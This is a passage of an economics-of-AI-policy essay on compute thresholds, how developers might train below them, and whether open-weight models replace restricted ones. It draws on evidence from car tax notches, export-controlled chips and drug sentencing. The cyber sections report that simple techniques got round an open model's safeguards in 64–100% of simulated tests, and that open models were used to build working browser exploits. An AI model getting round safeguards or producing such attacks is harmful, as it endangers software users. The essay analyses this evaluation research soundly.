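Published estimates of F are rough. The most detailed comes from The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest version then under negotiation. The estimate includes outside evaluators, technical documentation, a quality management system and five extra employees on San Francisco salaries, who would spend four months on a model trained with 10^25 operations and more than five months on one trained with 10^26. The total is about €1.0 million for the smaller model and €1.4 million for the larger.

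The Future Society calls compliance costs negligible, at 0.42% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and 0.07% for one trained with 10^26. These percentages are so low partly because the investment includes the full price of the chips, €1.36 billion for the larger model, even though the developer can reuse them. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimates, based on renting chips, put training costs at $7 million and $70 million. Compliance would add roughly 15% to the first figure and 2% to the second.

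In the small model, the dollar amount of the cost F matters, rather than the percentage. An F of $1.5 million would persuade a developer to cut a planned training run only if the run was no larger than about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, which is a reason to treat its cost estimate with caution, but some of its assumptions raise the cost, such as a second outside evaluation after an AI model fails the first.

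In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, the author asked several chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate the work of complying with it. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or $214,000 to $562,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. These guesses are weak evidence, and the chatbots read the bill before the 2026 amendments. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* describes compliance-cost estimates in general as "notoriously unreliable".

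Large developers' reactions also suggest that they can afford the paperwork. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, judged the most intensive requirements in a draft of the EU's code of practice mostly feasible for big companies, though he added that this didn't mean all was well. Gounardes and Bores (2025), who sponsored the RAISE Act, point out in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others signed the final code voluntarily. But the AI Act binds these companies whether they sign or not, and the code is one way of complying with it. Signing shows that they preferred the code to working out their own method, but not that they would pay the cost of complying if they could avoid it.

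Delay could cost a developer far more than staff. Suppose a model would earn $900 million in its first year and a testing requirement delays its release by a month. If the developer can't recover that month's income because rivals have released newer models, it loses $75 million. An F of that size would lead developers to shrink runs of up to about 2.5 × 10^26. California's duty to publish a report at release need not delay the release, but a duty to wait for an outside evaluator could.

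Fines also add to F, but only if the developer expects to break the rules or fears doing so by mistake. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the EU maximum would be $300 million, so even a 1% chance of that fine would add $3 million to F, twice The Future Society's estimate for the compliance work.

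### Carmakers and the steps in fuel rules

The United States taxes cars that use a lot of fuel, and the tax rises in steps. A car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon carries a tax of $4,500, and one rated at 14.4 carries $5,400. Since 1991, every step has fallen between a rating that ends in .4 and one that ends in .5. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) counted the taxed models on each side from 1991 to 2009 and found 150 just on the lower-tax side and 99 just on the higher-tax side. If both sides were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand.

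They then looked for the same pattern where carmakers had nothing to gain from it. Cars efficient enough to escape the tax did not bunch at .5, and neither did light trucks, which are exempt. As another check, they looked at Canada, which unexpectedly announced stepped taxes and rebates in March 2007. Carmakers had already designed that year's models, but they could still alter later ones, and they modified vehicles that were close to a step.

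A carmaker can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon late in development with different tyres, a thinner lubricant or a small spoiler. The work costs about the same however many cars it sells, but the tax applies to every car, so the change saves more on popular models. Sallee and Slemrod found that models with ten times the sales were about ten percentage points more likely to be on the lower-tax side of a cutoff. An AI developer has the opposite incentive, because it pays F once, however many customers it has, and loses more by selling a weaker model when it has many. Bunching should therefore be more common among developers with modest commercial prospects.

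Japan's rules draw their lines by weight, although the government wants to change fuel economy. They set lower fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, again in steps, so a carmaker can get an easier target by adding weight. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied all new vehicles sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,200 and 1,700 versions a year. They estimated how many cars would have been at each step without the rule by fitting a smooth curve to the number of cars at each weight, leaving out the weights at the steps.

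At 1,520 kilograms, where the target fell from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre, the curve predicted about 104 cars over eight years, but there were about 390. Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10% of vehicles heavier because of the rules, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which works against the policy's purpose, and are more dangerous to other people on the road. By a rough calculation, the added weight in each year's new cars will cause 103 extra deaths over the cars' lifetimes.

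The best evidence that the rules caused this came in 2009, when the government introduced new steps at different weights and the clusters of cars moved to them. Very small cars, for which the new target hardly changed with weight, mostly became slightly lighter as carmakers improved their fuel economy.

Compute thresholds resemble the Japanese rule because compute, like weight, is not what the legislature ultimately cares about. Training a smaller model does not necessarily make it safer. By contrast, the American tax rewards at least a small improvement in what it targets, although Sallee and Slemrod conclude that the benefits of these last-minute changes were smaller than their costs.

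### French firms with 49 employees

When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must, among other things, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and report every employment contract to the government each month. Many firms stop at 49. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records to study roughly 200,000 manufacturers and found sharply fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49.

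Firms with exactly 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size. About 12% had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52. Firms just below the line were also unusually productive for their size, as one would expect if some would otherwise have grown.

Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost of the duties from the firms' choices. Their economic model resembles the compute model above, with managers of different ability in place of developers with different values of v. It allows for a fixed cost at the line and a continuing cost for each worker. The best fit was a continuing cost equal to a 2.3% tax on labour. The total burden jumps by only about a fifth of one worker's annual pay when a firm crosses the line, then grows with each further employee. Firms that would have grown to between 50 and about 58 employees without the rules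 did better to stop at 49.

The clustering of firms at 49 workers accounts for very little of the rules' total cost. If wages adjust freely, the authors estimate that the rules cost 1.3% of national income, nearly all of which is larger firms' spending on compliance. Output lost because firms are the wrong size is only 0.02%. If wages adjust only partly, which they think is realistic for France, some workers lose their jobs and the total rises to about 3.4%. These estimates leave out possible benefits, such as fewer accidents at work.

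The French duties cost more as a firm grows, so they make even very large firms somewhat smaller. Most duties in the American AI acts do not grow in proportion to compute. A risk framework for a model trained with 10^27 operations may take more work than one for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26, but hardly nine times as much. These acts should therefore lead to few training runs just above the line and have almost no effect on the size of much larger ones.

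### Chips built for an export limit

The AI industry's clearest example of designing products to stay below a line comes from hardware. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export certain AI chips to China, and it normally refused one. A chip exceeded the ceiling only if it both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The processing score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with.

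Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but a 400-gigabyte link. In early 2023 it did the same with its newer and much faster H100, reducing the link from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 in the Chinese version, the H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote software to make better use of the slower link.

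In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped link speed from the test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to put a chip over the ceiling. It also created a lower tier, which began at 2,400 for chips above a certain density of processing power. The A800 and H800 both needed a licence under the new rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just over 1% below the lower threshold. Its processing speed is 85% lower than that of the H100, which scores about 15,800. But the rule did not count memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100, which makes it well suited to running a finished model.

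In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 as well, and the company recorded a $4.5 billion loss on stock and orders. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. A January 2026 rule let officials consider licences case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The test now included memory speed, which had made the H20 attractive. The H200 is below both limits.

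Nvidia openly designed these products to comply, so the avoidance is clear without statistics. But Nvidia had far more to lose than developers do under the AI acts. It could not sell a chip above the ceiling anywhere in China, a market worth billions of dollars, while the developer of a model above 10^26 operations has to do some paperwork. Nvidia could also keep selling the full H100 everywhere else, whereas a developer that cuts back a training run has a weaker model for all its customers, unless it pays to train a separate one for the regulated market.

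### Training runs near 10^25 and 10^26

Some well-known models lie just below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but they are not good evidence of avoidance. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, trained on 18 trillion tokens, comes to about 7.8 × 10^24. Meta had already released a Llama model with 70 billion parameters in July 2023, months before EU negotiators agreed on the threshold, and customers like this size because it runs on a small number of chips. In 2024 Meta also trained a model with 405 billion parameters using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold.

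xAI did most of the training for Grok 3, the first model Epoch AI places above 10^26, while President Biden's reporting order was still in force. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order, but Elon Musk had announced in early January that the main training run was finished. The release date therefore doesn't show that xAI waited for the order to be revoked.

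Epoch AI has also estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released that February. If GPT-5 took a fifth as much as Grok 4, as Epoch AI's comparison implies, it used about 10^26 operations, which is the American threshold. No American law with that threshold was in force when OpenAI released the model. The federal order had been revoked, and Governor Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks later. The EU's duties had just begun to apply, but GPT-5 would have been well above the European threshold, at about ten times that level. Epoch AI's explanation is that reasoning training on a smaller model offered a faster and cheaper improvement than another very large original training run, which would have been a reason to use less compute even without any law.

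Individual cases can't settle the question, and a statistical test would have little data. Suppose 20 models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26. About two of them would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26. If avoidance doubled that number to four, the result could easily be chance, since four or more would turn up without any avoidance about 14% of the time. Ito and Sallee, by comparison, had about 390 cars at a single step.

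Errors in the estimates make this worse. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are typically off by a factor of about two, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could easily appear in the data at 4 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26, and a real cluster below the line would spread across both sides. In a simulation of French firms by Garicano and colleagues, the bulge is visible when the typical error in firm size is about 15%, but almost impossible to see when the error is a factor of about 1.65. A very expensive duty would leave a wider, more detectable gap above the line, but the compliance estimates give little reason to expect such a gap.

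Researchers could restrict the test to models with published parameter and token counts, but many of these are open-weight models well below 10^26. A developer that trims its training runs to avoid duties also has little reason to publish the details, so the missing figures may include the runs the test is meant to detect. Collecting more published figures would not solve this problem. The available data are therefore weak evidence for or against avoidance, whether they show a handful of models below the line or no visible cluster.

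The European Commission is better placed to run the test than outside researchers. Providers of general-purpose models must record the compute they used in their technical documentation and give it to the Commission on request, even if the model is below 10^25. The American states have no such source, because a developer below 10^26 does not have to report anything to them. Even with those figures, the Commission would have to find out whether developers had trained smaller models or had merely chosen a lower estimate, because whoever records a quantity can create a bulge at a threshold without changing the quantity itself, as prosecutors can when they choose the drug weight to charge.

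If the Commission ever moves the threshold, it will create the kind of evidence that the Japanese reform of 2009 provided. Suppose it raised the threshold from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 and, over the next two years, a cluster of models just below the old line disappeared and another formed just below the new one. Cheaper chips and better training methods could not easily explain why both changes happened at the legal lines. To make this comparison, the Commission would need to collect compute figures for models on both sides of both lines before announcing the change.

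## Does another model or developer take the place of a restricted one?

When a restricted developer obeys the rule, another supplier can serve its customers instead, much as new drug sellers replace imprisoned ones. Even full compute records would not reveal this kind of replacement.

Another model will replace a restricted one only if people still want the capability, the substitute is close enough to satisfy them, the rule doesn't cover its supplier, and they don't have to wait long for it. If any of these conditions isn't met, the restriction holds, at least for a time.

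### Who needs a substitute, and how good it has to be

If a law only requires the developer to report a model, customers have no reason to replace it unless the developer withdraws it. If the law prohibits the model, they all need a substitute, but how good it must be depends on what they use it for. A software company wants a model about as good as the ones its competitors use, so one that is six months behind can be a poor substitute. That same model can be all that a criminal needs to break into hospital networks, even if better models exist.

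Substitutes can also be cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Defenders want these abilities too, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

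### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, slightly longer than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better.

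That test favors open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. Both would make the true gap longer.

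*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on another index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model at the time scored 60, so a short lag in months can still mean a wide gap in ability.

An overall score is a poor guide to any one danger, so AISI measured hacking separately. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag behind closed models had been six to ten months.

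AISI did little to draw out the open models' full ability, so it may have underestimated them slightly. It gives the network result less weight because it has few network simulations, and they lack active defenders. It also warns that the shorter lag doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large advances that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

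Later tests support that caution. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on an open-weight model from Moonshot, another Chinese company. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reports. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The index differs too much from AISI's tests to show whether the lag has grown. Closed models have also improved since. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, solved AISI's hardest simulation in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

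### A restricted model and its successor

Mythos Preview allows a direct test of whether another model replaces a restricted one, although no law restricted it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access only to selected companies because the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and delayed the public release of its parameters by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anyone could therefore download a model of the same kind less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

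In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple ways around GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. These results should be read with caution because Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer. If Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model matches the closed frontier of early 2026, before Mythos. It may therefore have been a weaker substitute than the figure of five months suggests.

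GLM-5.3 was still capable enough to do damage. Epoch AI's researchers used it to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases.

### Suppliers that the thresholds miss

The suppliers of these open models are mostly Chinese, and many of their models used too little compute to reach the European or American thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below both thresholds. xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, took an estimated 5 × 10^26, about 86 times as much, and is above both. The two models score about the same on the Capabilities Index, with 148 for Kimi K2.5 and 147 for Grok 4.

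DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, falls just short of the European threshold. The estimates for Kimi K2.5 and V4-Pro may each be wrong by a factor of ten, so either model may be above that threshold. Even at ten times the estimates, both would stay below the American threshold.

The Commission could designate such a model on the basis of its capabilities. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had the power to evaluate models and restrict access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). That power is strongest before release, because once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot withdraw those copies and users can remove the safeguards. A rule can also leave out open models altogether, as the White House's voluntary framework for checking the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly does (The Next Web).

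### Models withheld from Europe

If the AI Act were making lawful customers switch to other models, we would expect developers to be withholding models from Europe. Some have, but mostly for reasons other than the Act. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU.

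GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, chiefly data protection law and its limits on training with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. The UK has similar data protection law but no AI Act. GovAI attributes the gap between the EU's 11% and the UK's 7% to more aggressive enforcement of data protection in the EU and slower guidance on how those rules apply to language models, rather than to the act.

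The delays have also become rarer. Among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026, GovAI found none that a company had delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK. However, the act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period GovAI studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. A developer that was willing to risk non-compliance in May might be less willing now that it can be fined.

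Other recent cases also had causes outside the AI Act. Mythos Preview reached few Europeans because Anthropic chose its users, and in May the Commission was still discussing access with the company, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models. Apple delayed its new Siri in the EU in a dispute about the Digital Markets Act, which requires Apple to let rival assistants work with its phones, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*.

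GovAI counted releases, not customers, so its figures can't show whether Europeans switched to rival models while they waited. Claude 3 Opus was the only model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index during its delay. European users waited 71 days for the web version, but software developers could build on the model from the day of its US release, so many Europeans would not have needed to switch.

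### What a developer gains by moving abroad

The European and American laws apply to a model based on where people can use it. A developer that moves its headquarters from Paris to Singapore but keeps its European customers still has its European duties. To escape those duties, it would have to give up the customers. If it earns $200 million a year from them and compliance costs $1.5 million, it would lose more than $100 for every dollar saved. Keeping a model in-house may not work either. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that the EU act may still cover models a company never releases.

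This also protects compliant developers from foreign rivals, which have the same duties if they sell a similar model in the same market. The protection is weaker against a company that posts a model online but has no staff, property or income in Europe, because officials have little to seize if it ignores a fine. A rule that applies where training happens, such as a national ceiling on the size of training runs, gives developers a much stronger reason to move, because they can train in one country and sell in another.

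### Drugs and plastics that replaced forbidden ones

Chemists have long supplied near copies of banned drugs. Before 2018, American authorities mostly listed variants of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, as controlled substances one at a time. A chemist could alter one part of the molecule and sell the result until officials listed that too. Prosecutors could bring cases under a 1986 law on drug analogues, but they had to prove each time that the new substance was similar enough to a controlled drug. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration banned, as a class, all substances that differ from fentanyl in one or more of five specified ways. China, where many variants came from, adopted its own class-wide rule in May 2019.

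New variants then became much rarer. According to the GAO, law enforcement encounters with variants that had no individual listing fell from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in the next two years. The class rule may not fully explain the drop, because traffickers were also switching to ordinary fentanyl made in Mexico. Ordinary fentanyl was already illegal, and the new definition did not reduce its supply. American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 28,500 in 2017 to 36,400 in 2019 and 70,600 in 2021.

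The definition also missed nitazenes, opioids that a Swiss company first made in the 1950s. They act on the same receptors as fentanyl, and some are stronger, but their basic structure is different. They appeared on the European drug market in 2019. Six of the seven new synthetic opioids that the EU's drugs agency recorded in 2023 were nitazenes, and in Estonia they were involved in nearly half of drug deaths that year. China banned nitazenes as a class in 2025.

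Regulators restricted bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and till receipts, because it can mimic the hormone oestrogen. The EU banned it from baby bottles in 2011 and from receipts in 2020. Many manufacturers lawfully switched to bisphenol S, which is almost the same molecule. In a national survey of Americans in 2013 and 2014, about 96% had bisphenol A in their urine and 89% had bisphenol S, though the typical concentration of bisphenol S was less than a third as high. Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 laboratory studies in 2015 and found that bisphenol S was on average about a third as potent at mimicking oestrogen, with wide variation between tests. The switch may therefore have reduced the risk, but by less than a ban with no substitute would have.

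In December 2024 the EU banned bisphenol A from food packaging, along with any other bisphenol that officials have classified as hazardous in certain ways, including bisphenol S. The ban will cover more bisphenols as evidence accumulates and officials classify them, without a new ban for each one. But it doesn't cover a new bisphenol until someone has tested and classified it, and it came 13 years after the ban on bisphenol A in baby bottles.

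An AI law that covered every model distilled from a restricted one would resemble the fentanyl definition. It would cover near copies but miss a model with the same abilities that another company built independently. A capability threshold would cover both, just as a drug law based on effects would have covered nitazenes from the start. For an open-weight model, however, the test result may come after people have downloaded it.

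### What a few months are worth

If a replacement arrives within five months, one could conclude that the restriction failed, because attackers get the capability anyway, lawful customers have lost five months' use of it, and a careful supplier may have lost business to a careless one. One could also argue that five months without attacks are worth having, and that defenders can use the lag, which AISI calls a "preparation time".

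Which reading is right depends on whether defenders make repairs during the delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals with a new hacking model would cause $20 million of damage in the first month, and that repairs would then cut the damage by 10% each month. The total is 20 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or $200 million. If the criminals get the model five months late and defenders spend those months on repairs, the first month's damage is 20 × 0.9^5, or $11.8 million, and the total is $118 million. If defenders start repairs only when the attacks begin, the total is still $200 million.

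| During a five-month delay | Damage without the delay | Damage with it | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders make repairs | $200 million | $118 million | $82 million |
| Defenders do nothing until attacks begin | $200 million | $200 million | None, but it comes later |
| No defence is possible (damage over five years) | $1,200 million | $1,100 million | $100 million |

The length of the lag matters most when defenders are working. AISI's range for the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. On the same figures, a fall from ten months to seven cuts the damage avoided from $130 million to $104 million, and a fall from six months to four cuts it from $94 million to $69 million, reductions of roughly a fifth and a quarter.

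After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the companies with access found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before similar models became public, according to Fasano and colleagues. Finding a flaw does not by itself protect users, though, as the Firefox attacks show. The defenders' head start also depended on selective access. A rule that stopped Anthropic from building the model would have kept it from the defenders too, and they would have lost part of the benefit of the delay.

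Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts the damage would have been so large. He had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had become downloadable in April, with more attacks but no sudden change in the kind of risk. GLM-5.3 had by then been public for over a month with little visible harm. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October, and he now mostly stands by his view but is "nervous about it". If he is right, the $20 million in the example is too high, and a delay of any length is worth less. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

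If lawful customers would have gained $30 million a month from the model, a five-month delay would cost them $150 million, more than the $82 million of damage avoided. Customers lose less when a restriction gives trusted users early access, as Anthropic's did.

### A reporting duty and a ceiling

A reporting duty can be useful without delaying anything, because it gives officials information. Replacement weakens it only when customers move to a model that nobody has to report on. If a third of the people using covered models switched to GLM-5.3 or a similar model below the threshold, officials would still receive the same reports, but those reports would cover less of what people use. The legislature could correct that by adding a capability test, without stopping any model already in circulation.

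A single capable supplier outside the rule can be enough to end a ceiling's protection, in which case the ceiling only delays the restricted capability. The length of that delay is hard to infer from the measured lags of four to seven months, because those describe companies that can learn from leaders who keep releasing models. If a ceiling stopped the leaders, the followers would have to make the next advance themselves, which could take much longer. But a supplier that did so could then overtake the developers that obeyed the ceiling and keep advancing.

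## How a threshold on a product differs from a penalty on a person

Lawmakers can restrict AI models, but they can also punish the people behind them, by fining companies that break safety rules or imprisoning executives who ignore them. Since 1986, American federal drug law has based the person's penalty on the product, using the weight of the drug to set the shortest prison sentence a judge may normally give the seller.

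### Different standards

| | Threshold on a product | Penalty on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To select products for examination or control | To punish wrongdoing and deter others |
| Fault | Irrelevant | Usually intention, recklessness or negligence |
| Proof | A measurement or reasonable estimate | For crimes, proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| Proportionality | Duties should match the risk from the product | Punishment should match what the person did |
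| Retroactivity | New duties can cover existing products | Courts may not punish conduct that was lawful at the time |
| Error | Unnecessary work or a lost product | Undeserved punishment |

A company does not break California law by training a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. If it dislikes the duties that apply to that model, it can often design the next one to avoid them, whereas someone convicted of a crime cannot change what they did.

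An estimate that is good enough for a reporting duty may be too weak for a prison sentence. Suppose an official estimates a training run at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, with a standard error of 20%. The chance that the run really exceeded 10^26 is then about two in three. That would be enough in a civil case, where the government must show only that its claim is more likely true than false. Criminal courts don't put a percentage on reasonable doubt, but if they required 95% certainty, the estimate would have to be about 1.5 × 10^26.

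New duties can also apply to old products. The EU gave providers two years to comply for general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025. Congress could likewise require a report on a model from 2025, but the US Constitution would bar it from criminalizing that model's training after the fact.

Mistakes about products are also easier to correct than mistakes about people. If an official withdraws a wrong classification, the developer has lost some staff time and perhaps some sales. A court can free a wrongly convicted person but cannot give back the years in prison.

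### Grams of crack

In 1986 Congress set a minimum sentence of five years for trafficking 5 grams of crack cocaine and ten years for 50 grams. The thresholds for powder cocaine were 100 times as high. The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 raised the crack thresholds to 28 and 280 grams, which reduced the ratio to about 18 to one. A person sentenced for 60 grams faced a ten-year minimum before the change and a five-year minimum after it.

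Under the new thresholds, a single gram could still add five years to the minimum sentence, which was five years at 279 grams and ten at 280. By comparison, one more operation at a compute threshold adds paperwork that costs perhaps $1 million to $1.5 million.

*Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (Tuttle, 2025) covers 50,273 federal crack cases from 1999 to 2015. Until 2010, about 0.5% of them involved between 280 and 290 grams. After the change, the share rose to about 3.8%, or roughly 300 extra cases in five years.

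Sellers who adjusted to the law would have stayed just below 280 grams, but these cases clustered at or just above it. Tuttle used surveys of drug use and selling, along with police seizure records, to rule out a change in behaviour by sellers or police. The cluster did appear in federal prosecutors' files, and about 20–30% of the prosecutors were responsible for it.

Prosecutors can lawfully raise the weight because the sentence depends on all the drugs a person was responsible for trafficking. If police find 120 grams, an informant can testify about earlier sales, or the prosecutor can add drugs that other members of a conspiracy sold. Tuttle estimates that about 80% of the extra cases at 280 grams would otherwise have been recorded between 50 and 280 grams, though the margin of error is wide.

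The increase was 3.4 percentage points for black and Hispanic defendants and 1.4 points for white ones. Before 2010, the weights recorded between 60 and 280 grams were nearly identical across these groups, so differences in drug dealing do not explain the gap. The gap was larger in states where people more often searched Google for a racial slur, which Tuttle treats as suggestive evidence of discrimination.

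The standard of proof also mattered. Until June 2013, a judge could decide the weight on a balance of probabilities. The Supreme Court then ruled in *Alleyne v. United States* that any fact that raises a mandatory minimum must be proved to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, unless the defendant admits it. In prosecutors' records, the share of cases at 280 to 290 grams fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016. Despite the bunching, the 2010 act shortened sentences overall.

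Prosecutors also use their discretion to help defendants. In *Making the Crime Fit the Penalty* (2005), David Bjerk found that prosecutors were more likely to reduce a felony to a misdemeanour when a felony conviction would have triggered a sentence under a "three strikes" law, which sets long terms for repeat offenders. He later suggested that cases bunched at drug thresholds because prosecutors and defendants bargained the weight down. Tuttle's evidence suggests the opposite for crack after 2010, because most of the extra cases came from below the threshold. In both accounts, a rule meant to limit judges' discretion gives prosecutors more. Starr and Rehavi warn in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013) that studies of sentences alone miss these earlier decisions about charges and facts.

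AI law should take into account who records the compute total and what they gain from it. Developers count their own compute and have a reason to choose a low estimate. If a law made it a crime to exceed a compute ceiling and let officials reconstruct the total, the officials could choose a high estimate by including compute used in a failed run or to generate training data with another model. A criminal law would therefore need to define precisely what counts toward the total and require records that both sides could check.

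### Why penalties tend to rise

The legal scholar William Stuntz explained in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001) why American criminal law tends to become broader and harsher. Legislators win votes by looking tough after a frightening crime. Adding an offence or a longer sentence has few drawbacks for them, since prosecutors decide how often to use it. Prosecutors also gain, because they can use severe charges to bargain. The people most likely to go to prison have little political influence, and courts rarely intervene.

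Suppose a defendant faces ten years for 280 grams and has a 60% chance of losing at trial. The expected sentence is six years, so pleading guilty in return for a five-year sentence looks attractive. The ten-year minimum has helped the prosecutor even though no judge has imposed it.

Yet Congress reduced drug penalties twice, in 2010 and 2018, though it took 24 years to correct the crack thresholds. The First Step Act of 2018 cut the minimum for some repeat traffickers from 20 years to 15 and replaced a mandatory life sentence for others with 25 years. Cooper (2022) describes the result as a shorter expected sentence under the mandatory minimums. The 2018 act also let people sentenced under the old crack thresholds ask for shorter terms, which the 2010 act had not done. Members of both parties supported the changes, partly because prisons were expensive and the gap between crack and powder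 was hard to defend.

Stuntz's account has fitted AI law poorly so far, because AI developers are rich and well organised. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. The account could fit better as AI companies become less popular. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. A legislator may now risk little politically by proposing long prison sentences for a handful of executives.

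### Replacing a seller and replacing a laboratory

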